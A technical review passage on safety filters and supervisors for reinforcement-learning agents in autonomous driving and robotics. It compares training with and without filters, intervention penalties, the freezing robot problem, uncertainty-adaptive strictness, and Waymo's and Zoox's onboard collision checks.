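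The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agents on both tasks. In the circle task, the filter that simulated each action before approving it also made learning much faster and gave the highest return. Oh and colleagues think this is because driving fast near the walls earns points but often ends in a crash, so the filter kept the agent from wasting experience on crashes. The advantage was smaller in the goal task, where the direct route was often clear.

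Two details make the comparison less favourable to the filters. The violation counts cover only the driving tasks, which took 100,000 to 150,000 training steps. They leave out the two million steps used to train the filters' fallback policy, which had to learn where failures begin, presumably by failing in simulation. The paper also states that all methods used networks of the same capacity, but its appendix lists 64 units per layer for Constrained Policy Optimization and 256 for the others, which may have contributed to that algorithm's poor results.

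### The theorem's assumptions in traffic

Every supervisor for mixed traffic approves some unsafe actions or blocks some safe ones. If it wrongly approves entering a dangerous gap that saves time, the agent can learn to use that gap, because reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward.

The assumption of fixed rules is also hard to meet. It requires the probabilities of the next state to depend only on the current state and action. A human driver's desired speed and patience affect what happens next, but the twelve numbers in the 2019 agent's state don't include them. With a belief-based filter, the same positions and speeds can lead to different overrides depending on what the filter has already observed, so for the assumption to hold, the agent's state would have to include the belief. When several automated cars learn together at a merge, each car's environment changes as the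 others improve. Human drivers may also change. For example, they may cut in more often once they notice that automated cars always give way.

The third assumption, that the car uses the same filter after training, is restrictive even though the manufacturer controls whether it holds. A new prediction model or a stricter setting for rain would change how the filter treats the agent's proposals, so an agent that was optimal with the old filter might not be optimal with the new one.

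Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, consider the extreme case of an agent trained with no filter and filtered afterwards. They prove a limit on the loss:

J(filtered) ≥ J(original) − √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected return, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action. δ is an upper bound on how much the filter changes the action probabilities in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the filter changes nothing.

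The limit is too loose to be useful in practice at the two-lane agent's discount factor, γ = 0.99. The number multiplying ε · √δ is then about 14,000. Even with a small change of δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the formula allows a loss of 1,400 points, but the whole return could not exceed 100 if each step earned between 0 and 1 point.

### Agents that depend on the filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured both the benefit of training with a filter and the dependence it can create. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. The filter corrected the drone's actions only as much as it needed to find a safe path. The researchers subtracted the square of the correction, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward. They started each filtered training run in a state from which the filter could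 keep the drone safe.

The table gives average returns out of a possible 250. The last column measures how abruptly the drone's controls changed when the filter was on.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
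| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

The agent trained without a filter lost about 10% of its return when the researchers added one. It kept pushing against the limits and the filter kept correcting it, which made the flight jerky. Agents trained with the filter flew better with it, but those with small penalties could hardly follow the course without it. This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which guarantees good performance only with the filter in place.

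With a penalty weight of 10, the agent earned the same average return with and without the filter. It was still not safe alone, because every agent broke some limits once the filter was off. Part of the course lay just outside the permitted area, so an agent could earn points by leaving that area. The motorway agents of 2020 depended on their supervisor more dangerously, crashing in about a quarter of tests without it.

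The advantage of training with the filter was also smaller against a better baseline. An agent trained without the filter, but with a moderate penalty for breaking the limits, achieved a return of 210.3 when the filter was added after training, 2% less than the best result in the table. On a real drone, the difference was 1.5%. The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when filtered agents broke the limits in about 0.2% of steps and unfiltered agents in at least 67%. In one comparison, filtered agents needed two and a half times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took five times as long to compute.

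Another approach is to withdraw the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) compared switching a shield off after 1,000 training runs with slowly lowering the probability that it was active. The slow withdrawal kept performance close to that of a shielded agent and led to far fewer violations than training without a shield, though it did not eliminate them.

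### Making interventions rarer

Penalizing overrides breaks the tie between "left" and "stay" in the worked example. If each override subtracts 10 points, the value of proposing "left" falls from 104 to 94, while the value of proposing "stay" remains 104. In theory, the agent loses nothing in the long run, because it can propose "stay" itself and get the same result without the penalty.

An agent that is still exploring proposes some unsafe actions by accident, more often when it is near a limit. A large penalty can therefore teach it to avoid states that are safe and useful. This may be why the drone's return fell when the penalty weight rose from 10 to 100.

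Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had trouble with a fixed penalty per intervention in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the agent avoided interventions above all else and performed much worse. A fixed penalty had worked well in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, so the right size depends on the task. A penalty that grows with the correction at least reflects how far the agent's proposed action was from safe. Thumm and colleagues' shield could also begin a fail-safe stop partway through an action, and the agent may not have been able to produce the same movement with any single action.

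They propose checking further ahead instead. Each action of their agent lasts several time steps, but the ordinary shield checks only the next step followed by a fail-safe stop, so it can approve the start of an action and then have to stop the robot moments later. The new check covers the whole action followed by a stop. If this could lead to a collision, the system changes the action before it begins, either by trying random actions until one passes (proactive replacement) or by looking for a safe target close to the one the agent proposed (proactive projection).

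Replacement and projection were both tested on a simulated robot arm working near a person whose movements came from recordings. The ordinary shield triggered fail-safe stops in 2.5% of steps, and each method reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. In the navigation tasks, projection worked much better because random replacement often failed to find a safe action. The 0.25% includes only fail-safe stops, but each proactive change also overrides the agent. On a motorway, an early change of plan would be far better than sudden braking, but the agent could depend on it just as much.

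Changing how the filter chooses can also help an agent that keeps proposing a blocked manoeuvre. In Jun and Joa's parking simulation, the learned policy suggested four parking places with different weights. A filter that followed only the suggestion with the highest weight stopped safely when a wall blocked the way, but it did not park in any of the 50 scenes with the wall. Jun and Joa's filter instead chooses the safe path that best fits all four suggestions. With a two-second horizon, it parked successfully in 99 of 100 scenes, including those without the wall. It had no collisions, though all the obstacles were stationary.

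### Training on a physical car

An agent can skip simulation if a supervisor prevents crashes during training. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to drive a one-tenth-scale racing car directly on a track. The car drove at a constant 2 metres per second, and the agent controlled only the steering, using distances from a laser scanner.

The researchers computed the safe set from a map of the track. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into a fine grid of states. Starting with every state on the track, they repeatedly removed those from which no steering angle led to another remaining state, until there were none left to remove. While the car drove, the supervisor simulated the next state for each proposed steering angle. If that state was outside the safe set, a conventional controller steered the car back towards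 the centre of the track.

Each intervention counted as the end of a training run and gave the agent a reward of −1. The agent received no other reward, so the best it could do was avoid interventions entirely. It started with a random network and drove two laps, about 800 steps, pausing every 20 steps to update the network. Training took around ten minutes. At first the supervisor corrected most actions, but by the end it rarely intervened.

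Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the agent with one that had trained in simulation for 30,000 steps. On the real track, the agent trained with the supervisor completed a lap in 32.5 seconds and the other in 35.5. On a second track, where neither had trained, they took 10.1 and 12.8 seconds. The agent trained with the supervisor also steered much more smoothly.

The experiment doesn't show that real-world training caused the improvement. The agent trained in simulation had a different reward, based on progress along the track, and learned from crashes instead of interventions. Supervised agents also drove more smoothly in simulation. A fairer comparison would train two agents with the same supervisor and reward, one in simulation and one on the car.

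The car agent was not fully independent of its supervisor, but it depended on it less than the drone agents with small penalties did, probably because avoiding interventions was its only goal. In separate simulations on four tracks, agents trained this way completed more laps than conventionally trained ones, but on the Monaco track they still crashed in 5% of test laps run without the supervisor.

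The track had no other vehicles, which made the safe set much easier to compute. The grid had 65,600 combinations of position and heading for each square metre. Including one other car's position and heading at the same resolution would multiply the total by 65,600 times the number of square metres that car could occupy, before allowing for its speed or its driver's intentions.

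## Choosing how strict the supervisor should be

Every safety supervisor has at least one setting that determines how readily it overrides the agent, such as a distance threshold, a prediction horizon, an acceleration limit for other cars, or the fraction γ of the safety margin that the car may use in one step. Stricter settings block more dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones. At the simulated motorway merge, horizons beyond 1.8 seconds made results worse, and the motorway agents supervised with set-based prediction missed many of their goals.

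### Measures to read together

A designer who compares settings by a single measure can easily pick a bad one. The table shows how each common measure can mislead.

| Measure | What it counts | When it looks too good |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Runs that end in a crash, or crashes per kilometre | The car rarely gets anywhere |
| Near misses | Moments when the distance or time to collision falls below a chosen limit | The car keeps out of traffic |
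| Intervention rate | Share of proposed actions that the supervisor replaces | The supervisor overlooks dangers |
| Average speed | Distance covered per unit of time | The car takes risks |
| Completed manoeuvres | Merges, turns or trips finished in the time allowed | The car forces others to brake |
| Harsh braking | Braking beyond a chosen limit | The car is too slow to need it |
| Computing time | Time needed for one decision | An average hides a few very slow decisions |

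A car can have a low collision rate but rarely complete its manoeuvre. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, simulated left turns across dense traffic at an intersection without signals. With a fixed barrier-function filter, 3.4% of runs ended in a violation (a collision or a breach of traffic rules), compared with 7.9% with the researchers' own, more flexible filter. The fixed filter also kept the car further from others, with an average closest approach of 12.1 metres, compared with 5.7. But with the fixed filter, the car ran out of time in 88.1% of runs and completed only 8.5% of its turns, compared with 86.3% with the flexible filter. That is 40 violations per 100 completed turns with the fixed filter and 9 with the flexible one.

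The car with the fixed filter averaged 3.2 metres per second and covered about 80% of its route, so it typically got stuck on the way. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, it found no opening, swerved right and ended up in a long standoff with other cars.

The way the researchers chose the settings may have contributed to the car getting stuck. The car got stuck almost as often with a second fixed filter, whose settings they had picked by searching for the lowest violation rate, and a stuck car does best on that measure. The agents also trained with these filters on, so they may never have learned to cross the intersection.

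### When an intervention is worth the delay

Suppose the agent proposes to drive past a slower car whose driver might cut in. Let p be the chance of a cut-in, C the cost of a crash and D the cost of the delay if the supervisor makes the ego vehicle hold back. Assume for now that every cut-in leads to a crash if the agent goes ahead, and that holding back always prevents it. Going ahead then costs p · C on average, while holding back costs D whatever the driver does. The supervisor should block the action when

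p · C > D, or equivalently p > D / C.

If a crash is as bad as 1,000 delays, the supervisor should block an action whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.1%. The regret-based supervisor of 2019 acts only if its model predicts a lane change, which corresponds to a chance above 50%. That threshold would be right only if a crash were no worse than two delays.

In an invented example of such a rule, the ego vehicle passes 10,000 gaps, and a driver cuts into 1 in 100 of them. The supervisor's predictor is right for 83% of drivers who cut in and 83% of those who stay. This is close to the regret model's 83.33%, although that was an overall rate.

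| | Driver cuts in | Driver stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervenes | 83 | 1,683 | 1,766 |
| Supervisor lets the agent proceed | 17 | 8,217 | 8,234 |

The supervisor misses 17 cut-ins and intervenes needlessly 1,683 times, so about 95% of its interventions are needless. Drivers who stay in their lane outnumber those who cut in by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are cut-ins.

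An intervention can be worthwhile even if it turns out to be needless. After a warning, the chance of a cut-in is 83 / 1,766, or 4.7%, so blocking is worthwhile if a crash is more than about 21 times as bad as a delay. Without a warning, the chance is 17 / 8,234, or 0.2%. If a crash is more than about 484 times as bad as a delay, the supervisor should block at every gap, and the predictor makes no difference. A crash is surely worse than 484 short delays, so the rule in this form would never let the ego vehicle pass anyone.

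Assuming that every cut-in causes a crash is too pessimistic, because either driver can usually brake. If only 1 cut-in in 100 ends in a crash, both limits rise a hundredfold, to about 2,100 and 48,000 delays. At ten seconds per delay, the upper limit is about 135 hours of lost time, which may be worse than a dented bumper but is not as bad as a serious injury.

Holding back also carries a risk of its own, since a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. If this happens with probability r and costs C_r, the supervisor should block only when

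p · C > D + r · C_r

where p is now the chance of a crash. In the example, the 83 correct interventions prevent 0.83 crashes on average if 1 cut-in in 100 would have caused one. If 1 needless intervention in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the 1,683 needless ones cause 1.7. The supervisor would then cause twice as many crashes as it prevents, although the rear-end collisions might be milder.

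A gentler response improves this balance. Easing off the accelerator delays the car only slightly and rarely surprises the driver behind, so the supervisor can do it on weak evidence and save hard braking for when a collision is close. The supervisor built by Nageshrao and colleagues braked harder the shorter the time to collision.

The share of interventions that are needless also depends on where the supervisor uses its predictor. The share is 95% if drivers cut into 1 gap in 100, but falls to 65% if they cut into 1 in 10, which is more plausible when they are stuck behind a slow car. At 1 gap in 100, most interventions would be justified only if the predictor still caught 83% of cut-ins while raising false alarms for fewer than 0.84% of the drivers who stay in their lane.

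Waiting for several warnings in a row would reduce false alarms but increase misses. If the predictor's errors were independent from one step to the next, requiring three warnings would cut needless interventions from 1,683 to 49, but the supervisor would catch only 57 of the 100 cut-ins. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a supervisor that uses a wrong estimate of how long a driver needs to change lanes will make the same mistake at every step.

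### The freezing robot problem

In dense traffic, the chance of a conflict depends partly on what the ego vehicle does, because drivers make room for each other. The blocking rule treats that chance as depending only on the other driver.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied how a robot moves through a crowd when its planner doesn't account for this. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, even though a usable path typically exists. They called this the freezing robot problem.

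*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that predicting individuals more precisely is not enough to get a robot through a crowd. Many researchers had tried this because the region where each person might be grows with time until the regions together cover every path, as worst-case sets do on a motorway. But the planner also predicts each person's path as if the robot were absent. Suppose several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the planner has an exact prediction of where each will go if nothing gets in the way. It still finds no gap and sends the robot around the whole group, although the people would have stepped aside.

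The same thing can happen at a merge. Suppose cars on the through lane all travel at 25 metres per second with 15 metres between them. A merging car 5 metres long would have 5 metres in front and 5 behind. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe distance between cars at equal speed is 7.5 metres, so a supervisor that enforces it rejects every gap, however accurately it predicts the traffic. A driver on the through lane could create the missing 5 metres by driving 1 metre per second slower for five seconds, but a supervisor that assumes constant speeds cannot predict that.

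Trautman's remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly, assuming that all of them try to avoid collisions. Trautman tested it in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. At close to one person per square metre, the version that also modelled where people might be heading did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version.

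The planner that did not expect people to make room was thus less safe as well as less efficient, because evasive manoeuvres can be dangerous too. In one run, its robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. But expecting people to make room does not transfer directly to cars, because a driver at 25 metres per second cannot stop almost at once, as a pedestrian can, if the planner has misjudged them.

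### Expecting other drivers to yield

A planner that assumes other drivers will cooperate can also be wrong. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compared planners with different assumptions about how other drivers respond. All the planners used the same neural network for prediction and the same method for choosing a path. The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

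| Planner | Lane merges completed | Collisions, on-ramp merge | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 37.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Predicts responses to its previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 10% |
| Expects the single likeliest response to each plan | 62.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Considers several responses, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 30% |
| Mustafa and colleagues' full method | 75% | 0% | 5% |

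The planner that did not model its influence on other drivers completed the fewest lane merges, as expected from the freezing argument. It was also the slowest on the ramp, and it still crashed in 10% of runs. The three planners in the middle rows merged more often because their predictions included other drivers' reactions, but they overestimated how likely an approaching driver was to yield.

The full method generates several possible responses by the other driver to each path the ego vehicle might take, and updates their probabilities at each step along the path. This favours paths that reveal what the other driver intends. For example, the ego vehicle may edge towards the neighbouring lane, then merge if the other car slows down or wait if it doesn't.

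The evidence is limited. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, and zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The merge percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 runs. The ego vehicle also averaged less than 4 metres per second, which leaves much more time to correct a mistake than motorway speeds do.

Edging forward may let a supervisor avoid freezing without relying on other drivers to yield. The supervisor can approve the first metre of a merge if the ego vehicle could still safely abandon it, and approve the rest only once the other driver has made room. The belief-based filter described earlier can compute in advance when such a move is safe. A rigid distance threshold would block even the first metre.

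### Strictness that follows the agent's uncertainty

A filter with a fixed setting corrects a confident, well-trained agent as strictly as a highly uncertain one. Two systems from autumn 2026 instead become stricter when the agent is uncertain.

The flexible filter of Li and colleagues works with an agent that ranks actions by the average of the worst quarter of their possible returns, a measure called conditional value at risk. To do this, the agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, not only the average. An action that returns 100 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise averages 80 overall but only 20 over its worst quarter, so it would rank below an action that always returns 60.

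Five neural networks make these estimates independently. The agent's uncertainty, σ, combines how much the five disagree with how widely the bad outcomes vary within each network's estimate. In simplified form, the filter then accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state) − δ(σ)

where h is the safety margin and δ an allowance that shrinks as uncertainty grows. The allowance is positive until σ reaches its 95th percentile, and negative beyond that. Above the 97.5th percentile, the filter tightens twice as fast. To predict the next state, the filter assumes that other cars keep their velocity, and a further network corrects the result for errors in this model. If the proposed action fails the test, the filter looks for the closest acceleration and steering angle that pass.

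Li and colleagues compared their system with seven earlier learning methods and with versions of itself that lacked some parts. The table shows some of the results from the test with ordinary traffic and random destinations. Each run ended in one of three ways.

| System | Completed | Violation | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no filter | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s |
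| Backup policy takes over above a risk threshold | 43.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% | 6.5 m/s |
| Best earlier method | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 8.7 m/s |
| New agent, no filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 7.8 m/s |
| New system with fixed filter | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.8 m/s |
| New system with flexible filter | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s |

The new learning method alone halved the violations, and adding the flexible filter cut the remaining violations by more than half. But speed fell slightly, and a few more runs ended without a result. Each decision took 21.88 milliseconds on average and always less than 60, within the 100 milliseconds available, though the tests used a server processor and a powerful graphics card.

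The difference between the last two rows is weaker evidence for the benefit of adapting to uncertainty than it seems. The flexible filter's allowance is positive up to the 95th percentile, so it is looser than the fixed filter in roughly 95% of cases. A fixed filter with a looser setting might also have freed the car, but the comparison did not include one.

The looser condition also weakens the guarantee. At the boundary of the safe set, where h is zero, a positive allowance lets h fall below zero. The ordinary barrier condition rules this out if the model is correct. The allowance could explain some of the remaining 4.5% of violations, but so could errors in the model.

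The agent's caution can freeze the car as well. When Li and colleagues ranked actions by the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the worst quarter, the agent began to treat normal situations as highly dangerous. A designer therefore has to set the agent's caution and the filter's strictness together.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) varies only γ, from a strict 0.08 when confidence is lowest to a permissive 0.55 when it is highest. Every value in this range keeps the car safe as long as the filter's model is right, so changing γ doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the earlier example, the car with 10 metres of margin before it must brake could hold its speed for four steps at γ = 0.55, but would have to brake at once at γ = 0.08.

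The test of the filter used a small simulated racing car, with no other traffic. The agent, which steers and sets the speed from laser scans, had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners. A second network, trained on the agent's observations, measures confidence by trying to reconstruct each scan. A poor reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar scene. The filter checks whether the car could still brake to a stop with its wheels straight, fully left or fully right.

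The test tracks had sharper corners, some to the right. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps with each filter at the grip its model assumed, and another 60 with about 43% less grip, without updating the model.

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, reduced grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
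| Varies with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

Like the strict filter, the varying filter had no crashes, and it was slightly faster than the permissive one. Its advantage over the strict filter was small, since the strict filter was only 1.2 seconds per lap slower with the expected grip and 0.5 seconds slower with less grip. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary.

The filter also benefited from a coincidence, as they acknowledge. The confidence measure cannot detect a slippery track, but it fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those were also the places where the lack of grip mattered. On a slippery track with familiar corners, the filter would presumably have stayed permissive.

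The same problem is worse in traffic, because a driver who is about to cut in can be part of a familiar scene. Confidence based on familiarity would then be high, and the filter would loosen just before it was needed. Li and colleagues' measure handles this better, because if some drivers cut in during training and others did not, the returns vary widely and the uncertainty rises. But it can reflect only the kinds of driver that the agent trained among, which in their simulation were all versions of IDM that yielded according to right of way.

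### Separate checks in driverless cars

Waymo and Zoox, which operate driverless taxis in the United States, say their cars carry a separate onboard check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that learns partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. A generative model proposes the car's path, and a separate onboard validation layer verifies it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer also uses AI. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

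This is the same basic arrangement as a safety supervisor. Neither text explains how the layer predicts human drivers, what the car does when the layer rejects a path, or how often the layer intervenes. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the layer resembles any of the research designs more closely.

Zoox (2026) describes an extra layer of collision checking that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the planned path is safe or to intervene. Separate perception matters because a checker that relied on the main system's perception could not react to a car the main system had missed. The Next Web (2026) calls this part of the design unusual. Zoox does not publish how often the checker intervenes or how it makes predictions.

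According to its own account, Zoox decides whether its cars are ready for the road mainly by estimating the number of miles per collision, per injury and per death from simulation and real driving. The estimates must show that the cars are "significantly safer" than human drivers on similar roads. Zoox accepts that this measure cannot cover rare emergencies, so it tests those separately and also tracks near misses and compliance with traffic rules. Needless braking would affect the main measure only if it led to a collision.

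Outsiders cannot yet check the result. According to The Next Web, Zoox does not disclose its fleet's current figure. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) says the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

A recall file on Zoox kept by NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, describes needless braking that ended in a crash. On April 28, 2024, a Zoox test vehicle was driving itself in San Francisco with a safety driver on board. A motorcycle between the lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from the vehicle's left side to its right. The software wrongly anticipated a collision and "braked unnecessarily hard", and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle. Zoox introduced an interim measure the next day.

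The document attributes the braking to the driving software without identifying the component, so the crash can't be blamed on the separate collision checker. A single case can't show how often needless braking causes crashes, but it does confirm that the risk on the right-hand side of the blocking rule, r · C_r, is not zero.
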